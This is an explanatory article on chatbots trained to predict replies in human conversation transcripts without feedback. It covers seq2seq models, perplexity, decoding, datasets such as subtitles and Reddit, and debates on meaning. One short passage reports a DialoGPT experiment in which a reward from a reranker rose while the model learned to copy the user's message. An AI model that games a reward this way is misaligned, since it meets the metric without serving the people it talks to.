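# Chat models trained on human conversation transcripts without feedback

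## How a network learns to chat from transcripts

One way to make a chatbot is to collect many conversations between people, give a neural network the start of each, and adjust the network until it predicts well what the next person wrote. The network has no task to complete, such as booking a table, and nobody grades its replies. Several research groups built systems of this kind around 2015. These transcript-trained models tend to write fluent replies that are only loosely connected to the conversation or to the facts. A reply can ignore the previous message, contradict an earlier reply, or state a falsehood.

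### Rules, modules and stored replies

Chatbots are much older than this method. ELIZA, a 1966 program, imitated a psychotherapist with simple hand-written text rules that turned the user's statements into questions. A later program, PARRY, used similar hand-written rules to imitate a paranoid patient. According to *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Serban, Lowe and colleagues, 2015), clinicians could not tell PARRY from real patients.

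Engineers who wanted a system for a practical job, such as giving out train times, usually split the work into modules. One module predicts what the user wants, another tracks details such as the departure city, a third selects an action and a fourth puts it into words. Engineers can train each module with machine learning, but each then needs its own labelled data, so people have to go through recorded dialogues and mark what the utterances meant. This works well in a narrow domain. Mathur and Singh (2018), in *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents*, cite SUNDIAL, a 1993 telephone enquiry system with a 96% success rate on flight enquiries in English, though they attribute that figure more to the narrowness of the job than to the quality of the language processing.

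Retrieval needs neither rules nor labels. The program stores a large set of past exchanges, finds the stored message most similar to the new one, and returns the reply that message received. A person wrote that reply, so it reads well, but they wrote it to somebody else. Shang, Lu and Li (2015), in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, argue that such a reply is hard to adapt to the new message, and that matching on features such as shared words often fails to separate good replies from bad ones. Retrieval came first largely because a program needs a lot of computing power and huge collections of text before it can write replies from scratch (Scotti, Sbattella and Tedesco, *A Primer on Seq2Seq Models for Generative Chatbots*).

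Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, made an early attempt to generate replies from scratch using machine translation. They took about 1.3 million Twitter conversations, kept the first post and first reply of each, and trained a standard translation system with posts as the source language and replies as the target. Without modification, the system learned that the best translation of an English phrase into English is the same phrase. Given a post about a soup that "smells gorgeous", it returned almost the whole sentence, ending in "you smell gorgeous!". Ritter and colleagues had to filter out and penalise overlapping phrases before they got anything like a reply. Raters then preferred the system's output to that of retrieval, and in 15% of cases they preferred it to the reply a person had sent.

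Neural networks were first used to score replies, then to write them. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, collected 127 million triples of tweets (an earlier remark, a message and a reply) and kept 29 million after filtering. Their network compressed the earlier remark and the message into a list of numbers and used it to estimate how probable each word of a reply was. In their tests, the network only rescored candidates proposed by a translation system and a retrieval system. Shang and colleagues trained a network to write the replies itself, using 4.4 million post-and-reply pairs from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Five raters judged the replies to 110 test posts. They rated the best version's replies suitable in 39.3% of judgements and neutral in 37.1%. Retrieval was somewhat behind,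 at 29.8% suitable and 38.7% neutral, and translation was rated suitable in only 5.6%.

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) cites both of those papers as earlier work, although Mathur and Singh credit Vinyals and Le with the first conversation model trained end to end. Their version is the simplest and the easiest to follow in detail, with a single network, a single training objective and no hand-made features.

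### One exchange, word by word

Vinyals and Le give the example of a two-turn conversation in which the first person writes "ABC" and the second replies "WXYZ", with each letter standing for a word. The network is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one part (the encoder) reads a string of words and another (the decoder) writes one.

The encoder takes in A, B, and C in order, followed by a marker for the end of the message. At each step it updates a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The decoder receives only the final version of this list, so it can't use any information about "ABC" that the list doesn't contain. Vinyals and Le call the final list a "thought vector", though it summarizes only one sentence.

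The decoder starts from this summary and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the reply. The person in the transcript wrote W, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to W. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The decoder then receives W as its next input, even if it gave another word a higher probability, and predicts X. Next it predicts Y given W and X, and so on up to a marker that ends the reply. *Dialogue Generation* (Gradu and Chen, 2020), a set of lecture slides, uses the common name for this practice, teacher forcing.

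Adding up the steps gives the loss for the whole exchange:

loss = −[ log p(W | ABC) + log p(X | ABC, W) + log p(Y | ABC, WX) + log p(Z | ABC, WXY) + log p(end | ABC, WXYZ) ]

The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over millions of exchanges. This is maximum likelihood training, which makes the replies people gave as probable as the network allows. When a conversation has more than two turns, the input is everything said so far, joined end to end.

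Researchers usually report the outcome as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per symbol. In an invented example, the decoder gives the five correct symbols (W, X, Y, Z and the end marker) probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/512, so the total loss is the natural logarithm of 512, about 6.24, and the average per symbol is about 1.25. The perplexity is therefore about 3.5, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among three and a half equally likely symbols at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a large Google chatbot called Meena, explains perplexity as a measure of how accurately a model anticipates what people will say next.

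Researchers compute perplexity on conversations held back from training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Two perplexities are comparable only if the test conversations and the vocabulary are the same, because choosing among 8,000 word fragments is a different problem from choosing among 100,000 whole words.

### From probabilities to a reply

When a user types a message to the finished model, each word the model produces becomes its next input, because there is no true reply to supply. The network outputs only probabilities for the next word, so a decoding rule must choose the word.

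Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step. It is fast, but a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial replies, extending all of them, and dropping the least probable at each step. Shang and colleagues kept ten partial replies. Beam search aims to find the most probable reply overall, but it can miss it.

Sampling gives up on the most probable reply and draws each word at random according to the probabilities. Developers can tune the draw with a setting called temperature. If z is the raw score that the network gives to word i, the probability at temperature T is

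p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all words j.

At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities stay as the network learned them. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. A low temperature therefore favours common, safe words, while a high one makes both mistakes and rarer words, such as names, more likely.

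The decoding rule strongly affects a chatbot's replies. Adiwardana and colleagues asked one network "Why do you like the ocean?" under two rules. Most of the ten best replies from beam search were variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it", differing in little more than punctuation. Sampling produced replies about snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology, though the network's perplexity was the same in both cases. Meena's standard rule is a compromise that draws 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and keeps the most probable. A chatbot may seem dull as much because of its decoding rule as its training, so the sample conversations in older papers are hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers used.

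### A helpdesk and a film library

Vinyals and Le trained one model on narrow material and another on broad material. The narrow material came from a chat service where specialists helped people with computer problems. A typical conversation ran to 400 words, with clear labels showing who was writing. Vinyals and Le used 30 million tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) for training and held back another 3 million. The network was small, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a single layer of 1,024 LSTM memory cells, which can carry information over many steps. It reached a perplexity of 8, compared with 18 on the same data for an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences.

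The broad dataset was OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. Training used 62 million sentences, or 923 million tokens, and validation used another 26 million sentences. This network had two layers of 4,096 cells and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Its perplexity was 17, compared with 28 for a five-word n-gram model. Vinyals and Le also tried an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the input instead of relying on the summary alone, but it made no significant difference to perplexity.

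The sample conversations are more informative than the numbers. In one, a user reports trouble with a VPN, a secure connection into an office network. The helpdesk model generates questions about the operating system, the error message, and whether the user is at home or at work, then directs the user to a web page that did contain information about VPN access. The user writes "yes, now it works!". Nobody had programmed any of these steps. A little later the model produces "you are other than", followed by a placeholder for a name and a smiley, which is meaningless. A second session, about a crashing browser, goes wrong sooner. The model generates "is it windows xp or windows 7?" after the user has already said the operating system is Linux.

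The subtitle model drifted more. Asked what morality is, it answered with a question about altruism. Pressed for a definition, it produced "i don't have ethics", then, some turns on, "you're not a cop". Told to be moral, it came back with "be a man!". By the end it was "not in the mood for a philosophical debate". Each of these is a line that could come from a film, and several even sound like replies to the line before. What they don't do is add up to an answer, or to one person's view of anything. (The same model gave its job as lawyer and then as doctor, depending on the wording of the question.)

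Vinyals and Le selected these samples, so they show what the models could do but not how often. They report that, apart from an opening exchange of pleasantries, most of the test questions they asked the subtitle model were absent from its training data, which rules out simple lookup for those questions. They also had people compare the model with CleverBot, an older chatbot, and the new model did better. They thought the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function", but doubted that it could deliver realistic conversation without substantial changes.

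### Where the conversations come from

A network of this kind is only as good as the conversations it imitates. Serban and colleagues estimated that it needs hundreds of millions or even billions of words. Nobody could pay people to hold that many conversations, so researchers used existing material, and every source had its own flaws.

Subtitles are perhaps the worst transcripts to train on, because the files do not mark who is speaking. Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as one character's turn and the next sentence as another character's reply. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) makes a similar assumption about lines instead of sentences, and acknowledges that it is often false. When one character speaks two sentences in a row, the network learns the second as a reply to the first. *Deep Learning Based Chatbot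 Models* (2019) notes that the files also contain scene descriptions and other text that nobody speaks. Film dialogue also depends on images that the network cannot see, as when a character sees Frank and greets him.

Lison and Bibauw (2017), in *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal*, tried to measure and correct the problems in subtitle data. They started from 95.5 million subtitle utterances and matched part of the collection against scripts of 1,069 films and 6,398 television episodes, which name the speakers, unlike subtitles. Then they kept only pairs where the speaker changed, just two people were talking, and the reply mentioned no character names or unknown words. That left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the total. Most subtitles had no matching script, so the excluded pairs were not necessarily bad, but most could not be checked this way. Lison and Bibauw used the clean pairs to train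 a second network that gives every pair in the full collection a quality weight. A retrieval model trained with these weights picked the true reply out of ten candidates 47% of the time on film dialogue, up from 44%, and 56% on theatre plays, up from 52%. These gains are small, and the human evaluation was inconclusive.

Social media avoid the speaker problem because the data show who is replying to whom. On Twitter, each reply links to the post it answers, and the old limit of 140 characters kept exchanges short enough to resemble chat. Weibo had the same limit, and each post in Shang and colleagues' collection has about 20 different replies. In one example, a post about eating a fish sandwich, one user objects that it is 11 in the morning, another says that it sounds yummy, and a third asks which restaurant. All three replies are fine, so the network has to spread its probability over all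 of them. Before training, Shang and colleagues deleted advertisements and trivial replies such as "wow", and kept only the first 30 replies to each post because later ones tended to go off topic.

Reddit discussions branch because several people can reply to the same comment. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treated each path from an opening post to a final comment as one conversation. Filtering left 147 million conversations from 2005 to 2017, totalling 1.8 billion words. The filters removed web links, repeated words, offensive phrases, text that was probably not English, and replies made up almost entirely of very common word sequences. These paths can differ from ordinary conversations because five comments may come from five strangers, and the training text doesn't identify who wrote each one.

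Technical chat rooms offer longer exchanges with a purpose. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) collects almost a million dialogues from help channels for the Ubuntu operating system, with over 7 million utterances and an average of eight turns per dialogue. A busy chat room records many overlapping conversations in a single log, so researchers have to separate each two-person dialogue from the rest. Ritter and colleagues avoided this step by using Twitter. Researchers still use the Ubuntu dialogues. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025), for example, uses them to test whether a model can tell the real next message from randomly chosen ones.

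### Larger networks, same loss

Between 2015 and 2020 the networks and the data grew enormously, but the training objective stayed the same. DialoGPT, the Microsoft model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit, replaces the separate encoder and decoder with a single transformer, a type of network in which every word can draw directly on all the words before it. It treats a whole conversation as one long text to continue. The probability of a reply is still the product of the probabilities of its words.

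Zhang and colleagues built DialoGPT from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already trained to predict the next word of general web text. Starting from GPT-2 helped the smallest version, with 117 million parameters (adjustable weights), quite a bit, but it barely helped the version with 345 million. On BLEU, a score for word sequences shared with human replies, the larger version got 16.92% after training on Reddit alone and 16.96% after starting from GPT-2. Judging by BLEU, the general text seems to have added little for a network of that size with that much conversation to learn from.

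Meena took the same approach further, with 2.6 billion parameters and 867 million training pairs, each with up to seven earlier turns as context. Training took 30 days on 2,048 specialised processor cores, during which the network passed over its 40 billion words of social media conversation 164 times. Adiwardana and colleagues tested whether a plain end-to-end model could get close to human conversation through size alone, and concluded from human ratings that it could. Meena's perplexity was 10.2 (lower is better). This can't be compared with the small helpdesk model's 8, because Meena predicted fragments of words in conversations on any subject.

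Large language models first learn by the same word-by-word prediction. At this stage they are called base models, and they train on general text, of which conversations are only a part. Developers then tune base models to act as assistants, usually with a good deal of feedback. The chat assistants in wide use in 2026 are therefore not transcript-trained models, though the first stage of their training resembles the method in the 2015 papers.

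### What counts as training without feedback

Feedback is any signal that scores the model's own replies, such as a human rating, a reward computed by a program, or a successful booking. Training is without feedback if no such score changes the network's weights. Serban and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between learning from a fixed collection of dialogues and learning through live interaction with people or simulated users. In a fixed collection, the other person never reacts to anything the model wrote.

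Plenty of human judgement can enter without crossing this line. Zhang and colleagues' filters embody opinions about what a good reply looks like, but they apply to replies that people wrote. So do Lison and Bibauw's quality weights. In a generative version of their method the training program minimises

Σ w(i) · L(r(i), f(c(i); θ))

where c(i) is a conversation so far, r(i) the reply a person gave, f the network with weights θ, L the ordinary loss and w(i) the quality weight. A low w(i) tells the program to care less about imitating that person. It carries no verdict on anything the network produced. Developers can go further and hire people to write model conversations from scratch, and the network will still be imitating.

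Adding inputs doesn't introduce feedback either. A developer may give the network a short description of the speaker, or an encyclopedia article, alongside the message. The prediction then depends on this text too, which can greatly narrow the range of likely replies, but the loss still measures the improbability of a human reply.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of DialoGPT that samples 16 candidate replies and uses a second network to pick the one from which the user's message is easiest to guess. This reranking resembles feedback because it scores the model's own replies, but it is a decoding rule, like beam search and temperature, because it happens after training and doesn't change the weights.

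Adversarial training does involve feedback. A second network is trained to distinguish human replies from machine replies, and its output is used to train the first. No person rates anything, but the model's own replies are scored and its weights change as a result. The same is true of an experiment that Zhang and colleagues tried and abandoned, in which they used their reranker's score as a reward during training. That score measures how easily the user's message can be guessed from the reply. The reward rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message, because a message is easiest to guess from a copy of itself.

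## What predicting the next reply teaches and what it leaves out

When nobody scores the model's replies, the training loss alone determines what the network learns. A network that minimized this loss would assign each reply the probability with which people send it, so its replies would not necessarily be good.

### The lowest possible loss

Write h(r | x) for the fraction of people who send reply r after the visible text x, and q(r | x) for the probability that the model gives to r. The word-by-word losses in the "ABC" example add up to −log q(r | x). Averaged over all the replies that people send after x, the loss is

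average loss = −Σ h(r | x) log q(r | x), with the sum running over all replies r.

This splits into two parts:

average loss = −Σ h(r | x) log h(r | x) + Σ h(r | x) log [h(r | x) / q(r | x)]

The first sum is the entropy of the human replies, which measures how much they vary. It doesn't depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals h for every reply. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would therefore end at q = h.

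This also explains why perplexity on conversations stays well above its theoretical minimum of 1. People answer the same message in different ways, so even the best possible model can't predict every reply with certainty.

### A calendar the transcript omits

Suppose the message "Can you make it tonight?" appears many times in the data, and people answer yes 60% of the time and no the other 40%. Each person checks a calendar and answers truthfully, but the transcripts don't include the calendars.

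The best model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and its average loss is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4, or 0.673 nats (units of information measured with natural logarithms). A more confident model that gives "yes" 0.9 has a higher loss of 0.984 nats, and the extra 0.311 is its divergence from the human replies. The best model gives the same 0.6 whether the calendar is empty or has a wedding in it. If the input included the calendar, the model could put all its probability on the right answer and the loss would fall to 0. The 0.673 nats is therefore the information about the calendar that the reply carried, which is what the person asking wanted.

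Changing the decoding rule doesn't solve the problem. If the model samples, its answer matches a given person's calendar 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always picking the most probable reply raises this to 60% but tends to make a chatbot dull.

Real conversations depend on far more than a calendar. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat everything a speaker believes as one hidden variable, w. The model never sees w, so its target is an average over all the speakers who might have produced the text:

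p(text) = Σ p(w) p(text | w), with the sum running over all belief states w.

One example is the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." A legendary Viking is a more likely source than someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit, but both contribute to the text's total probability.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring a gap like the one in the calendar example. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict the human side of conversations with ChatGPT, then tested it with and without a short description of what the user wanted. On PRISM, a collection of conversations from outside the training data, perplexity on the users' words was 14.92 without the description and 7.42 with it, a difference of about 0.70 nats per token. On held-back conversations from the same source as the training data, it fell from 5.60 to 4.33,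 or about 0.26 nats per token. Both differences probably overstate how much knowing a speaker's purpose helps prediction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, wrote the descriptions after reading each whole conversation, including the turns that the model then had to predict. The model had also trained with descriptions, so it may have done worse without them than a model trained without any.

Grammar depends on words that the model can see. In "the dogs are barking", the plural "dogs" requires "are" rather than "is", and nearly every sentence in the data contains a similar example. Bender and Koller (2020) are generally sceptical of language models, but in *Climbing towards NLU* they accept that these models learn subject-verb agreement. Turn-taking is just as visible, since answers follow questions and one goodbye follows another. By contrast, one person's plans for one evening appear in the data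 once, if at all, so a model can learn how often people are free but not whether that person is free that evening.

The 2015 model trained on subtitles did well when the answer was in the text. It produced "david" when told "my name is david" and asked for the name, and "john" when the name was John. When Vinyals and Le asked for its own name and date of birth, it produced Julia, July 20th and 1977. The text didn't determine those answers, so the model produced plausible ones.

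### Four ties a reply can lack

A reply to a message, such as a friend's "Can you make it tonight?", can be well formed but unanchored, meaning that it is not connected to the message, a consistent speaker, the earlier conversation or the facts.

- "Mine is the blue one" has no tie to the message. The question and the reply are enough to reveal the fault.
- "Yes, my husband will drive me" has no tie to a stable speaker if the same person said last week that she had never married. Noticing this takes other things she has said, perhaps in a different conversation.
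- "Yes, which restaurant is it?" has no tie to the earlier conversation if the friend wrote three turns ago that she was cooking at home.
- "Yes, I'm free all evening" has no tie to the facts if the person is working until midnight. It fits the question, the speaker and everything said so far, so only a check against the world can expose it.

The samples in Vinyals and Le include all four problems. The reply "You're not a cop" is unrelated to the message it answers. In another sample, the speaker claims to be a lawyer and then a doctor. A third asks which version of Windows the user has, although the user has already mentioned Linux. The subtitle model also gets facts wrong, answering "seventy-two" for ten minus two and "three, i think" for the number of legs on a spider.

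The middle two ties can overlap, because a speaker may contradict herself within a single conversation. A useful rule is to count any contradiction about the speaker (her job, family or opinions) as a speaker fault, and to reserve the other label for losing track of what the two people have established.

### The perfect imitator

Some of these faults come from bad imitation, and a larger network or more data might fix them. Others would remain even in a hypothetical model that imitated perfectly, with q equal to h for every visible text.

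A model that perfectly imitated its training conversations would ignore a message only as often as the people in them do, which is rarely. But subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so a model that perfectly imitated them would sometimes continue the message when it should answer it.

A perfect imitator of human replies can be consistent only with the part of the conversation it is given. A specialist who has just read "i am using linux" doesn't ask which version of Windows it is, and a perfect imitator given those words wouldn't either. But Vinyals and Le trained their subtitle model to predict each sentence from the one before, so a perfect imitator of those pairs would have only the previous sentence to be consistent with.

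The model presents itself as the same person only some of the time. Once "I'm a lawyer" appears in the text it can see, its later replies would fit that statement, as people's replies do. Before that, it picks a job at random from the ones people give, so it may claim a different job in the next conversation.

A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this happening. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets even where they conflict. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close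 to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had learned how each type of author writes but had no single set of beliefs of its own. In 2026, Anthropic similarly proposed that learning to predict text makes a large language model able to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional AI systems.

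Perfect imitation helps least with facts. A model that imitated people perfectly would get ten minus two right nearly every time, because people do, but it would also repeat a popular mistake as often as people make it. It would still accept 60% of invitations, even though it has no schedule that could make it free or busy. Its own "yes" would then count as evidence about the speaker for the rest of the conversation.

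### Is prediction the wrong objective?

The objective that Vinyals and Le called wrong does not, they wrote, capture what people achieve by communicating, which is usually longer term and involves exchanging information. Spelled out, the argument against the objective goes like this:

1. People talk to achieve things, often over many turns.
2. Next-reply prediction gives no credit for achieving any of them.
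3. The words alone don't show what the speakers were trying to achieve.
4. So a network that only predicts replies learns the form of talk and not its use.

Training a model to predict the next reply does not reward it for achieving the conversation's goal. If the VPN ends up working in one helpdesk transcript and the user gives up in another, training counts the specialist's words in both the same way. In *The Problem(s) with Neural Chatbots*, Lowe makes a related complaint about the Ubuntu dialogues, which he had helped to collect. They suit a system built for a task, but they contain no reward signal to show whether the task was completed.

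In his slides on neural chatbots, Lowe discusses problems with data, network design and evaluation, then questions the entire premise. He asks whether training on fixed collections of dialogue will ever produce an agent that can communicate about anything, and answers "Probably not", because such training mainly teaches the statistical structure of language. He wants systems to learn the function of language as well, and to connect words to what they observe. As an alternative, he mentions putting simulated agents in a physical environment where they have to communicate to solve tasks.

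Bender and Koller argue that words don't show what their speakers want. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to do, such as inform, request or socialise. Understanding an expression then means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system given only expressions cannot work out the intents, however much text it gets.

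Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well, since it mostly requires coherent text. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, and A may well accept it. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, they argue, because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to anything. GPT-2, the model that DialoGPT started from, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the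 same emergency.

The octopus is effectively a transcript-trained model, and the catapult episode explains well why people overrate chatbots. A supplies the meaning that the reply lacks. The bear episode is less convincing. If the octopus could predict B's reply to every possible message, including A's message about the bear, it would send A whatever useful advice B would have sent. So Bender and Koller must also claim that it could never predict that well. They argue that people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But that assumes that it memorises. Researchers can test whether a network can generalise from old messages to new ones, and one poor reply from a 2019 model doesn't settle the question.

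Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java programs can't learn what the programs do, because the text doesn't include the results of running them. Colleagues pointed out that some code contains unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and Bender and Koller accept that these offer partial grounding, at least to a learner whose developers have equipped it to recognise them. Helpdesk transcripts contain something similar when a user writes "Yes, now it works!" right after the steps that solved the problem.

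### What text reveals about its speakers

The usual reply to the argument is that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model that can infer those things from earlier words will predict later words better. Training the model to predict text therefore rewards this inference, even though it isn't an explicit objective.

The calendar example works the same way if the visible text includes the day. Suppose people say yes 90% of the time on Fridays and Saturdays and 48% of the time on the other five nights, which still averages 60%. A model that uses the day has an average loss of 0.587 nats, down from 0.673. It has recovered 0.086 nats of the information in the calendar, even though the calendar isn't in the text. It would need another clue to recover any of the rest.

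Andreas collects cases in which trained networks picked up clues of this sort. One network was trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit inside it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. When researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another experiment, networks were given descriptions of simple laboratory procedures, and researchers could tell from the networks' internal states whether a beaker was full or empty. When they edited a beaker's state to empty, the networks stopped generating instructions to pour it out. In both experiments, changing the internal state changed the output, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. Andreas notes that the experiments reveal only narrow aspects of belief and intention,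 all in English, and that other studies found models had trouble keeping track of things when the text used negation.

There is also a mathematical result about what prediction could teach in principle. It concerns entailment: one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In the simplest version of the proof by Merrill and colleagues, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. After "I have two cats", such a speaker is as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are certainly true. "I have a dog" is less likely, since only some people with two cats also have a dog. So, for any sentences x and y,

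x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y. Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues prove a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief. If $ marks the end of a text, the condition becomes

x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

A perfect imitator of such speakers would therefore have probabilities that encode which sentences entail which others. Learning this by counting sentences would take an impractical amount of data, so a real model would have to generalise. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, for entailments between four-word sentences, and 10^17 for ten-word sentences.

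Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the second test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard datasets, and generally did better with models that predicted text better. But the results ran in the opposite direction from the theory, which holds that entailed sentences should be rare because speakers avoid saying what they have already implied. The models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than other sentences. The theory seems to be wrong about speakers, because people repeat themselves, sum up and explain. In real text, the share of sentences that followed from the ones just before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news. Merrill, Wu and colleagues estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce about one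 such sentence in 100,000.

This is evidence that next-word prediction teaches something about meaning, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument. Entailment is a relation between sentences, and a network could judge it correctly without connecting the word "cat" to any cat. Bender and Koller accept that models learn a useful reflection of meaning, and the disagreement is partly over how much one can do with it.

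For conversation, the more direct test is whether a model can tell what a speaker means. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, gave models short exchanges with two possible replies and asked what each reply was meant to convey and why a speaker might prefer it. In one exchange, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" and the reply is either a plain yes with an explanation or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored the models' answers out of ten against reference explanations. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and models generally reached 8 or more after tuning on examples and on human preferences. The gap may partly reflect style, because an assistant, GPT-4o, wrote the reference explanations, which people then checked, and a tuned model is more likely to write like an assistant.

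A yes-or-no test of implied meaning avoids that problem. In an earlier study, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7% on this test, not far above guessing. Yu and colleagues repeated it on newer base models. OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.5%, and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion scored 63.8%. The smallest of these models beat the largest, so size alone can't explain the results. Yu and colleagues credit the amount and quality of the training text. The small Qwen3 model was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

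It is easier to work out what one remark implies than to follow what somebody wants over several turns. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base models with versions tuned to be assistants at predicting what people do in bargaining and negotiation games. Base models predicted better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons across different wordings of the prompt. The tuned models were ahead in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining and 39 to 33 in negotiation. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 and 56 to 1. The most likely explanation is that base models make better use of earlier moves, which begin to reveal a player's aims. The comparison is relative, so it doesn't measure how well base models predict people in absolute terms. Base models also learn from far more than conversation, and a network trained only on chat transcripts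 may pick up less about what people want.

So the claim that words don't show what speakers want is too strong, and so is the conclusion that prediction teaches only form. But prediction still gives no credit for success. A model that can infer what a helpdesk specialist is trying to do will use that to predict the specialist's next message. Since specialists usually try to fix the problem, the model will often produce steps that fix it. Where specialists tended to give up or close the chat early, the model will do so at the same rate. The loss is equally low whether the reply it correctly predicts helps or gives up, unless developers add a reward for how the conversation turns out.

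## Generic replies

Early transcript-trained models often answered "I don't know" to questions that anyone could answer, such as what their name was. This is the best-known example of a generic reply, which fits almost any message and so contains little that is specific to the one it answers. Other examples are "I'm OK" and "Oh my god!" A generic reply is usually grammatical and seldom contradicts anything, so a single one can pass unnoticed, but the fault becomes obvious when a model gives the same reply to message after message.

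A short reply can be specific. "Peter" answers a question about a name and fits few other messages, while "I don't know what you are talking about" fits nearly all of them. An honest "I don't know" isn't a fault either. If a stranger says they don't know the way to the station, the person asking learns to try someone else. A transcript-trained model's "I don't know" doesn't carry that information, because training only taught the model how often people write those words. "Yes" is harder to classify because it fits a huge number of questions and still answers each of them.

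A model can also vary its wording without giving more information. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this problem from a lack of diversity. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" gives diverse but uninformative replies. If it always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz", its replies are informative but not diverse. Counting different words detects only the lack of diversity.

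### The most probable reply

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of film subtitles. They used beam search, keeping 200 partial replies at each step, to list the most probable replies. For "What are you doing?" the list began with "I don't know." (−0.86), "I don't know!" (−1.03) and "Nothing." (−1.06), while "I'm going home." scored −1.09. Each score is the average log-probability per word, so −0.86 corresponds to a typical word probability of about 0.42, and −1.09 to about 0.34.

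The gap was wider for questions with an obvious kind of answer. When the message asked for a name, "I don't know." scored −0.91 and "My name is Robert." scored −1.55. When it asked "How old are you?", "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. The network had learned what an answer to each question looks like, but it ranked those answers well below "I don't know."

In the training data, 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know". Li and colleagues call this a high rate for such a varied collection, and they partly blame the frequency of such phrases for the dull replies. But the network's replies to test messages were far more repetitive than the training data. Four strings made up 32% of its output: "Oh my god", "I don't know", "I don't think that is a good idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about".

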